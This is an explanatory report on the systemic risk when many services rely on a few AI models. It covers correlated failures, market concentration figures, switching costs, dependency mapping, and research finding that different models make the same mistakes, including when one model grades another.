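# Systemic Over-Reliance on a Few AI Models: The Risk, How to Detect It and How to Address It

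## What does it mean for a society to rely too much on a few AI models?

Systemic over-reliance on AI means that many users or essential services act on wrong AI outputs, or are unprepared for the AI becoming unavailable, so that the harm spreads beyond any one of them. The worry has grown because a handful of companies supply the models behind a very large number of products. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and 2.5 million businesses using its products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Whether use on that scale amounts to over-reliance depends on what people do with the answers and what they would do without them.

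### How one model comes to sit beneath thousands of services

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Such a model first learns from enormous amounts of unlabelled material, for instance by predicting missing words in sentences. Developers then fit it to a particular job with further training or just written instructions. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common base for many specialised models.

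Most people use a model only through a system built around it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from over 30 countries, distinguishes between the two. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Outside companies also build systems, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. The report gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that one company builds on another company's model.

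In this arrangement, the company with the chatbot has no copy of the model. If the provider changes the model, the chatbot's answers change, and if the provider switches the model off, the chatbot stops working. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A business that runs its own copy can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the model, but the copy keeps any flaws it had when it was downloaded.

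Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while answering one more question costs very little, so few hospitals or banks would consider training their own. They rent access instead, often from the same provider. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) puts the number of extensions built on these models at "many thousands" and describes the models as "invisible yet pervasive". If the same model writes a clinic's letter to a patient and an airline chatbot's replies to a customer, neither person can easily find that out.

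### The AI Security Institute's definition

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of ideas for researchers applying for grants, includes an entry on "systemic over- and under-reliance". It describes over-reliance as occurring when many users or infrastructure companies rely excessively on AI and start acting on incorrect outputs, or when they are unprepared for AI systems suddenly becoming unavailable. The institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, set up the grants to study the risks that come from deploying AI across society, beyond the capabilities of individual models.

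The two halves describe different problems. In one, people keep relying on a model without noticing that its answers are wrong. In the other, the model is unavailable and everybody knows it. Checking the answers helps only with the first problem. A fallback, meaning a prepared way to carry on a task without the model normally used for it, helps in an outage, but people who have not noticed that anything is wrong have no reason to switch to it.

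As a definition it is slightly circular, since it explains over-reliance by excessive reliance. The missing part, how much is too much, is the first of four research questions that the institute attached to the entry:

1. What degrees and kinds of reliance are acceptable, given how substitutable the models are and how critical the tasks?
2. How can researchers develop robust safety and security standards for AI use in these settings, with the whole system in view?
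3. What do failsafe mechanisms and contingency plans for AI failures look like in each context?
4. How do existing power dynamics shape the way people interact with AI and rely on it?

The institute did not elaborate on the fourth question. One plausible reading is that the people who decide to rely on a model are often not the people affected by its mistakes. For example, a manager might buy the software and double the caseload, leaving the clerk who is supposed to check each answer without enough time to do it.

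The entry covers under-reliance in a single sentence, but including it changes the aim of the exercise, because a policy of simply using less AI would not answer the institute's question. The same list describes AI tools that could make emergency response faster and more effective, and others that could widen access to legal information. A fire service that refuses a tool that would have spotted fires sooner also does harm, and if every fire service refuses it, that harm is systemic too.

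The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 projects, chosen from over 300 applications and funded with up to £200,000 each. Most of the grants went to topics other than reliance, and none of the project titles mentions it. The closest projects include one on how automation affects operators' skills, one on investigating and learning from systemic incidents, and one on overseeing language models in clinics.

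### Criticality and substitutability

Criticality is how much harm follows if the task a model supports is done wrongly or not at all. Substitutability is how quickly and how well another model, older software or people could take over that task.

A doctor's surgery might use the same model to write its monthly newsletter and to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the newsletter gives the wrong date for the flu clinic, a few people turn up on the wrong day. If the model marks a message about chest pain as routine, someone may die. The sorting is far more critical, even though both jobs use the same model and the newsletter may well use it more.

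If the model is unavailable one Monday morning, the newsletter can wait until somebody writes it by hand. The receptionists can read forty messages themselves if someone on the staff still knows which symptoms to look for. They probably can't if there are four hundred messages and the team joined after the software was introduced. Substitutability therefore depends on the surgery as much as on the model, and it can decline over the years without anyone intending it.

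For the sorting task, an outage might even be safer than silent degradation, because the staff know at once that they have to read everything. When the model degrades silently, they have no such warning, because it still answers on time and in the right format while its answers become less accurate.

A surgery that loses its AI model can hire a temporary receptionist or sign up with a rival product. But if every surgery in the country uses the same model and it fails, they will all need replacements at once, and there may not be enough receptionists or enough capacity at the rival. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues, with UK financial firms in mind, that a firm judging how replaceable its model is has to consider what the rest of its sector depends on, and that no single firm can see enough of the sector to do that fully. A sector can therefore become fragile even when each firm's choice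 of model is reasonable.

### What systemic over-reliance is not

Systemic over-reliance is different from one person's misplaced trust in a chatbot, though people often confuse the two. Organisations can test for personal over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that an organisation deliberately give its staff faulty AI advice, see who notices, and repair any resulting harm. Most of the paper's remedies focus on the individual user, though it adds that widespread cases might point to a deeper systemic failure.

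Over-reliance on AI becomes a problem for society as a whole when many people make the same mistake at the same time. Ten thousand different wrong answers accepted over a year affect society much as ordinary human error does, but if ten thousand people accept the same wrong answer on one afternoon, the errors add up instead of cancelling out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which several trading systems misread a piece of news in the same way and cause a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices.

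Over-reliance is also different from market concentration. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines market concentration as the degree to which a small number of companies control an industry, leading to weaker competition and more control over prices. It separately defines a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the entire system. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. If three firms sold every model in use, but all their customers could switch supplier or go back to paper within an hour, competition authorities would have good reason to investigate, but the failure of one model would do little damage.

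The opposite case is easier to overlook. A hundred firms might compete to sell legal chatbots that all run on one provider's model, and the competition would hide their shared dependency. Spreading customers across providers doesn't remove the risk either, because several models can fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes this from the failure of a single model that hundreds of applications use.

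Finally, heavy use may not be over-reliance if the users have prepared for failures. Hospitals cannot work without electricity, so they keep generators. An organisation that sends a model a million requests a day, samples the answers for errors and regularly practises working without it may be less vulnerable than a small office that sends ten and has forgotten how to do the job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that shared models can produce correlated errors, and that whether these stay local depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards keep working.

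### Ten services and one model

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A small calculation shows how much this can matter even when no service becomes less reliable.

Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten run on one model and fail only when that model fails, the chance is 1%, or three to four days a year. In an intermediate case, a tenth of each service's failures come from a cause shared by all ten, and the rest are independent. All ten then fail together on about 0.1% of days, or about once every three years.

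| Source of the failures | All ten fail on the same day | At least one fails | Expected failures per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent causes | 10⁻²⁰ | about 9.6% | 0.1 |
| One-tenth shared, the rest independent | about 0.1% | about 8.7% | 0.1 |
| One shared model only | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The expected number of failures, shown in the last column, is the same in every case, so an average failure rate cannot reveal the danger. Each service's own record cannot reveal it either, because it shows one bad day in a hundred whatever the cause. Someone watching all ten services might conclude that the shared model was the safest arrangement, because 99 days out of 100 pass without any trouble.

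Even if the average is the same, the difference matters when ten failures on one day do more harm than ten failures on ten different days. As with the surgeries, this would be true of many services, because users can turn to the other nine when one is down but have nowhere to go if all ten fail at once. The case for worrying is much weaker for services that nobody would use as substitutes for each other, such as a newsletter tool and a photo editor.

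Safety engineers have worked with the intermediate case for half a century. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, credit the method to K. N. Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of failures that come from a common cause, which is 0.1 in the intermediate case. Adding components shrinks the independent term very quickly, because they would all have to fail by coincidence. But it does not change the shared term, so an eleventh service on the same model would not make a joint failure any less likely.

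Rausand and Lundteigen also split a common cause into a root cause, the underlying fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that fault. Their examples of coupling factors include shared software, design and procedures. For AI services, the coupling factor is the shared model, and the services that go down together when it fails make up its failure domain. Engineers can make faults rarer or make the components less alike. The second approach supports what researchers call a polyculture, in which organisations use different algorithms to make the same kind of decision, over a monoculture, in which they all use the same one.

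How large β would be for AI services is an open question. A checklist in one widely used engineering standard gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors in industrial safety systems, so 10% is high for equipment designed with backups. Services that happen to rent the same model were not designed to back each other up, so their β could be much higher.

Other simplifications can make the calculation overstate the risk of joint failure. Fleming's method assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, whereas a flaw in a model might affect only the services that ask it a certain kind of question. The example also holds the failure rate at 1% throughout, but a defence of sharing a model could reasonably start from the possibility that the shared model would be better run and fail less often. If it failed on one day in a thousand, the ten services would have a tenth as many failures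 in total, and joint failures would be no more common than in the intermediate case.

### From Stanford in 2021 to the international report of 2026

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Bommasani and colleagues used the word "homogenization" for the spread of the same few models across many applications. They reported that almost all of the best language-processing systems were already derived from one of a few models. They saw a great advantage in this, because any improvement to the base model benefits everything built on it. They also warned that it "creates single points of failure", since every adapted model inherits the defects of the original. Their example was inherited bias, which is a problem of wrong outputs.

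*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) put more weight on the risk of stoppages. If leading models came to direct production or business processes, an error in one could halt an industry and affect the wider economy. The paper compared such models with banks, which face closer scrutiny once they become systemically important, and raised the question of whether foundation models should be kept out of some critical infrastructure altogether.

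Governments took up the subject after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which led to an international review of the evidence. The review's first report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), warned that flaws in the dominant models could cause simultaneous failures across finance, cybersecurity and defence. The AI Security Institute's list came next and gave sudden unavailability the same weight as wrong answers. The full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 kept a section on single points of failure and noted that there were no established methods for modelling the effects of such a failure.

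The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on this subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they discuss reliance on a few models only briefly, among the institutional obstacles to managing risk. They add that a widely used model is difficult to repair after deployment because the repair disrupts the services that depend on it. They also cite research suggesting that models from separate developers may process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. If that is right, the chance of ten services failing together would still be well above 10⁻²⁰ even if each bought from a different provider.

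## Why does use gather on a few models, and how can the dependence be mapped?

A provider pays to train a model once, no matter how many people use it. In their 2023 paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argue that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The market has since grown and changed enough to test their argument.

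### Why bigger providers have lower costs

If training costs F and each answer then costs c to produce, the average cost of q answers is:

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose training costs $500 million and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. To break even, a provider that sells 10 billion answers has to charge 5.1 cents for each, while one that sells a trillion has to charge only 0.15 cents. A newcomer with an equally good model would lose money at the lower price until it had a similar number of customers.

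Vipra and Korinek also point to economies of scope, which arise when one company can serve several uses more cheaply than several specialised companies could. With small adjustments, the same model can plan a holiday and check code for errors, so the provider doesn't have to train a new one for each industry. This lowers costs but also makes unrelated industries depend on the same model.

Newcomers also struggle to get the chips, private data and experienced engineers that a leading model requires. Vipra and Korinek thought network effects, in which a product improves as more people use it, were relatively minor, although providers can use conversations with customers to improve their models. They also point out that a single producer would avoid the duplicated cost of training several large models for the same tasks, but with the drawback that it would have market power.

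They expected only the most advanced part of the market to concentrate. Slightly weaker models need fewer scarce chips and less specialised staff, so competition among them would stay intense. They also thought an early leader would have to keep spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution to stay ahead.

### What happened by 2026

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures publishes the most widely quoted estimates of market share. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), it estimates that Anthropic received 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The three together received 95%, up from 88% a year earlier.

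Open models, which anyone can download, accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. If both percentages describe the same market, the same amount of usage cost about a sixth as much on an open model as on a closed one. Vipra and Korinek expected a similar market, with a few expensive providers in the lead and cheap alternatives behind them.

The cheap alternatives have not yet taken much business from the leaders. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, studies what its business customers pay for. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* concludes that growth in business use of Chinese models "may be overrated", with no visible effect on how many firms pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price of a token, the fragment of text by which providers bill,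 fell 21% in a month.

OpenAI, the early leader, has lost its lead. Menlo estimates that it had 50% of the enterprise market in 2023, when Anthropic had 12%. New companies can still enter the market, at least if they are very rich. In October 2026 the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and Kharazian expects a three-way race, partly because SpaceXAI has enormous computing resources. So the companies that customers depend on may change over the years, but their number at any one time has stayed small.

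Spending probably overstates this concentration. If a firm moves a task to an open model at a sixth of the price, it depends on the new model as much as it did on the old one, but its spending on the task falls by five-sixths. The 19% is therefore more informative about systemic over-reliance than the 4%.

### How easily can customers switch?

In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought it unclear how easily businesses built on one provider's API could move to another. The technical connection is now simple to change, and a platform called OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models. What a firm has built around the model is harder to move:

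- **Prompts.** Staff have often adjusted their written instructions by trial and error until one particular model followed them reliably.
- **Fine-tuning.** A firm may have paid for extra training on its own data. If the provider doesn't release the model, the firm cannot take the adapted version elsewhere.
- **Connected tools.** A model that looks up records or issues refunds has to use other software correctly, and a replacement may use it differently.
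- **Contracts.** A firm that has committed to a minimum spend pays for the old model even after it leaves.

Much of the effort of switching models goes into testing. Changing the model that drafts a newsletter might take an afternoon, but a hospital that changes the model summarising its patients' records has to check again that the summaries are right, which could take months.

In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, BigDATAwire reported. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Market share still swung widely, which could happen without much switching because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimates that enterprise spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. Even if every customer had kept paying its old provider the same amount, more than four-fifths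 of the spending would have been new.

A firm can also buy from several providers at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that in a survey of 100 executives, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Early in 2026, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses in Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, double the share a year earlier.

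The October figures imply that the overlap has grown further. Of the businesses on Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or half of those paying for AI.

A firm that subscribes to two AI providers may still have no fallback. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. In that case the firm depends on both, and an outage at either provider stops one team's work.

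### The claim that three providers take 88% of enterprise spending

In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo's December 2025 report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimated shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, a total of 88%.

The 88% figure comes from a survey of 495 AI decision-makers at US enterprises that already use AI. Respondents reported how much of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's use and compared the results with published financial figures where it could. Menlo's report calls the individual shares "spend" but describes the 88% as a share of API usage. A few months earlier, Menlo Ventures (2025) had said its market shares measured usage, "not spend".

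The estimate is also narrower than the claim, because it covers only API use. Enterprises spent $12.5 billion on model APIs, about a third of the $37 billion that Menlo counted as enterprise spending on generative AI, and most of the rest went to applications. It would be more accurate to say that three providers handled an estimated 88% of US enterprises' API use in late 2025.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm's survey put its own investment in first place. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, based on the survey of 100 executives that The Decoder reported, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The two firms surveyed different people, so both results could be right, and they agree on which three companies lead.

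The 88% is easy to confuse with the 89% in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The 89% is a share of AI start-ups' revenues, so it excludes Google.

### What the user and spending figures count

For consumers, the main figures come from the companies. OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes the head of Google's parent company as saying that the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month would count in a monthly total like Google's but be missing from most weekly totals like OpenAI's. Many people also use both apps, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

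| Source | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | People using ChatGPT each week, September 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |
| Alphabet, in Rijo | People using the Gemini app each month, October 2026 | 1 billion |
| Menlo Ventures | Enterprise spending on model APIs, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
| a16z | Spending at the companies of 100 executives, around the start of 2026 | OpenAI about 56% |
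| Kharazian | Businesses on Ramp that pay each provider, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |

None of these sources measures how much harm a failure would do, and the averages don't show how much firms differ. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. The heaviest spenders are mainly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A clinic that relies on a model for a few urgent tasks that cost little would barely affect the totals.

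Use also varies by country. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Estimates of the size of the AI market differ widely. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion for US enterprises to the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A provider's percentage share means little unless the reader knows which of these markets it refers to.

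### The layers beneath an application

Suppose a clinic buys an application that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The clinic deals only with the seller. Behind the application, orchestration software fetches the patient's record, assembles a request and sends it to a model. The model runs on servers that its provider may rent from a cloud company. The servers need a data centre with power and cooling, and a network connects all the parts.

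The effects of a failure depend on the layer where it occurs. A flaw in a model can put errors into the notes of every clinic whose software uses it. If the orchestration software breaks, it can cut off several models at once, because requests to all of them pass through it. A power failure at the computing centre stops every model running there, whichever company made it. Two clinics could therefore buy rival applications built on rival models and still lose both at once if the models share orchestration software or a computing centre.

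Business ties between the layers make such overlaps more likely. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud supplier, and that Google was the preferred cloud supplier of Anthropic, a competitor of Google's own AI division.

Spending is a poor guide to how much a service depends on these lower layers, because software that costs far less than the model can still stop the whole service if it fails. Tully and colleagues estimated that companies spent $1.5 billion in 2025 on software for storing and retrieving data and orchestrating models, against $12.5 billion on the models' APIs.

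### How a firm can depend on a model without knowing it

Tully and colleagues found that enterprises bought rather than built 76% of their AI applications in 2025, up from 53% the year before. When a company buys an application, the supplier chooses the underlying model and may later replace it.

Cursor, a popular tool for writing code, built its own model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer that had decided against Chinese models could still have been using one through Cursor.

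Staff also bring in tools themselves. Tully and colleagues traced 27% of spending on AI applications to products that individual employees had adopted first. They thought the share might be close to 40% if subscriptions on personal credit cards were included. The purchasing department may not know about these tools until one stops working and somebody asks for help.

A firm can also become dependent on a model through an update to software it already owns, for instance when the maker of an accounting package adds an assistant that runs on an outside model. Menlo's totals, the best-known market figures, leave out such built-in features, and so do many firms' own records. Some firms may discover the dependence only during an outage like those of September 2026. A register of suppliers helps, but it can only include what the suppliers disclose.

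### Measuring concentration with a single number

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If four providers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose that the two largest providers run their models in the same computing centre. If it fails, both stop, so for this purpose they form one failure domain with a share of 70%:

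70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two requests picked at random depend on the same thing. Here, two requests have a 30% chance of going to the same provider and a 54% chance of sharing a failure domain.

It also has a direct connection to the risk of bad days. Suppose each failure domain has the same probability p of failing on a given day, independently of the others. As with the ten services on one model, the average stays the same: failures interrupt a fraction p of all use, however concentrated the market is. The variance, which measures how far individual days depart from that average, does depend on concentration:

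variance = p(1 − p) × index/10,000

When p is 1%, the standard deviation rises from 5.4 to 7.3 percentage points if the two largest providers share a computing centre.

The higher index applies only to failures of the computing centre. If one of the two models starts giving wrong answers, the other may be unaffected, so 3,000 is the better figure. A careful analyst would therefore calculate a separate index for each layer.

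Menlo's market share estimates give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of roughly 2,800 for 2025 and 4,100 for 2026. If OpenAI has 56% of the market, as a16z estimates, it alone adds more than 3,100 to the index. The two investors disagree about which company leads, but the market is concentrated by either estimate.

Above all, the index doesn't measure how critical each use is. If a provider with 10% of the market sorts the calls for every ambulance service in a country, and a provider with 40% writes advertising copy, the first adds 100 points to the index and the second adds 1,600. Yet the index for ambulance calls alone would be 10,000. It would make more sense to calculate the index separately for each task, starting with the tasks where failure does the most harm.

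The index also doesn't reflect substitutability, since it is the same whether customers can change provider in an hour or need six months. It treats models as independent unless someone has already found out what they share, so two models with the same undiscovered blind spot would count as separate.

### Mapping the links with Ecosystem Graphs

To find out what services share, someone has to record what each one depends on. Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) built a public database of these links, *Ecosystem Graphs*, which covers three kinds of asset: datasets, models and applications. An arrow runs from one asset to another when developers needed the first to build the second. One chain runs from GPT-4 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and from there to Microsoft Word.

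Each asset has an "ecosystem card" with details such as its developer, release date, size, licence, dependencies and permitted uses. The card for GPT-3, for example, lists the computing time used in training and the products built on the model. By 16 March 2023 the database held 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 links between these assets.

You can list the recorded products that might inherit a model's flaws by following the arrows forward from that model. The arrows also show hubs, which are assets that many others depend on. One hub was the ChatGPT API, and another was The Pile, a text collection that developers at several institutions had used for training. Two models trained on the same faulty text could make similar mistakes even if they ran in different data centres, and a market-share table would not show the connection.

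The map was never close to complete, since it included only seventy of the many thousands of applications built on these models. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data. The arrows also don't show how much each application uses a model, so one that sends ten requests a day looks the same as one that sends ten million.

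Keeping such a map current takes constant work. Bommasani and colleagues relied on volunteers to propose entries and maintainers to check them, and their published count dates from the week of GPT-4's release, before most of today's models existed. Later that year, Bommasani and other researchers published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, including how people use their models. The index can show which companies withhold information, but it does not supply the links missing from the map.

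More recent data on payments and traffic help fill in the missing weights. Ramp can see which providers its customers pay, but not what they use the models for. OpenRouter can count the tokens that pass through its platform, but it sees only the developers who use it. Menlo Ventures says AI agents now generate 80% of those tokens.

The providers have much of the remaining information, including which companies use their APIs, how many requests each one sends, which computing centres handle them and how much spare capacity there would be if a rival failed. But a provider may not know how critical the requests are. If the clinic's notes reach the model through a software company's account, the provider can count that company's requests without knowing how many clinics they come from or whether the doctors could manage without the notes.

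## Do different models make the same mistakes?

A clinic worried about errors in its AI-written patient notes could have another company's model check them. The second model helps only if it catches the first one's mistakes. If it makes the same mistakes, the clinic pays for two models and the errors stay in the notes, which the clinic may now trust more than before.

### What a second opinion is worth

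Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of the questions (20% of 20%). Now suppose that in a test, both are wrong on 12%.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 64 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both models wrong | 4 | 12 |

Each model is equally accurate in both columns. But the second model correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions the first gets wrong with independent errors, and only 8 with overlapping errors.

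*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of this overlap. The paper is about outcome homogenization, in which every system fails the same people more often than would happen by chance, as when every employer's screening software rejects the same applicant's CV. The measure is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance, and here the ratio is 12% / 4% = 3.

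The correlation between the two models' errors describes the same overlap on a different scale:

correlation = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 when two models fail on exactly the same questions.

The two measures can give very different impressions. If each model were wrong on only 1% of questions and the correlation were still 0.5, both would be wrong on about 0.5% of questions. That is about 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent, although joint failures would be far rarer than in the first example. A high ratio may therefore just mean that the models rarely make mistakes.

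### Why agreement needs correcting

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so a count of how often two models agree has to be corrected for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two independent models that are each right half the time. Without this correction, models would appear to become more similar whenever they became more accurate.

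How often two wrong models agree also depends on how many wrong answers are available. On a yes-or-no question, they must agree. With four options, three are wrong, and two models that pick among those three at random will agree a third of the time. With ten options, they will agree a ninth of the time. This matters to the clinic because identical wrong answers look like confirmation, whereas different ones would at least give someone a reason to check.

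Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built both corrections into one score. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, on questions with n options, the agreement to expect by chance is:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The score is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the models actually fill:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

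If each question has four options, chance agreement between the two models with overlapping errors is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. Both models are right on 72% of questions. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint failures, they agree on another 7.2% of questions. The observed agreement is then 0.792, and the similarity is 0.4.

Where possible, Goel and colleagues use the probabilities each model gives to all the options instead of its chosen answer. Two models that give an answer probabilities of 51% and 49% are almost the same on that question, even if they choose different answers.

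### Commercial systems before the chatbots

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test on commercial products. It analysed records from 2020 to 2022 for nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three systems judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised spoken commands, and three read emotions in faces.

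On all eleven datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In one set of recordings, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%, so with independent errors all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings. They actually all failed on 12.9%, almost five times as many.

Improvements to these products did little for the people whom every product failed. Only 10% of a system's improvements were on cases that both of the other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. For example, Amazon's text system became more accurate on one dataset between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 cases that all three systems had failed, but it also began to fail on 78 others that the other two already got wrong, so the number of failures shared by all three did not fall.

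In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Kathleen Creel, who worked on the study, points out that providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people.

Human experts can also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. However, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected by chance on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

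### Hundreds of language models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 350 language models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

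| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more than chance would predict. Which group of models is more alike depends on the measure. Agreement is 3.3 times the chance rate on Hugging Face and 1.8 times on HELM. But as a share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, HELM's models are higher, at 40% compared with 34% for Hugging Face's.

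Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict overlap. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, and having the same basic architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. So on HELM, pairing a good model with a mediocre one reduced overlap more than choosing models from two companies, but the clinic would have to accept a less accurate model to benefit.

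Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with their own score. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

If that trend is real, it both helps and hurts the clinic. Suppose the error rate of the two example models falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8. They will then be wrong together on about 4% of questions, down from 12%, so the clinic will have fewer bad notes and less need for a second opinion. But the second model will be right on only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes, down from two-fifths, so its opinion will also be less useful.

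Shared mistakes also distort the results when one model grades another, which is a common practice. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Across nine graders, models that made mistakes similar to the grader's received better marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this happens because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself.

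In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure does not measure the models' errors alone. Whether applicants are worse off overall also depends on how employers compete for them.

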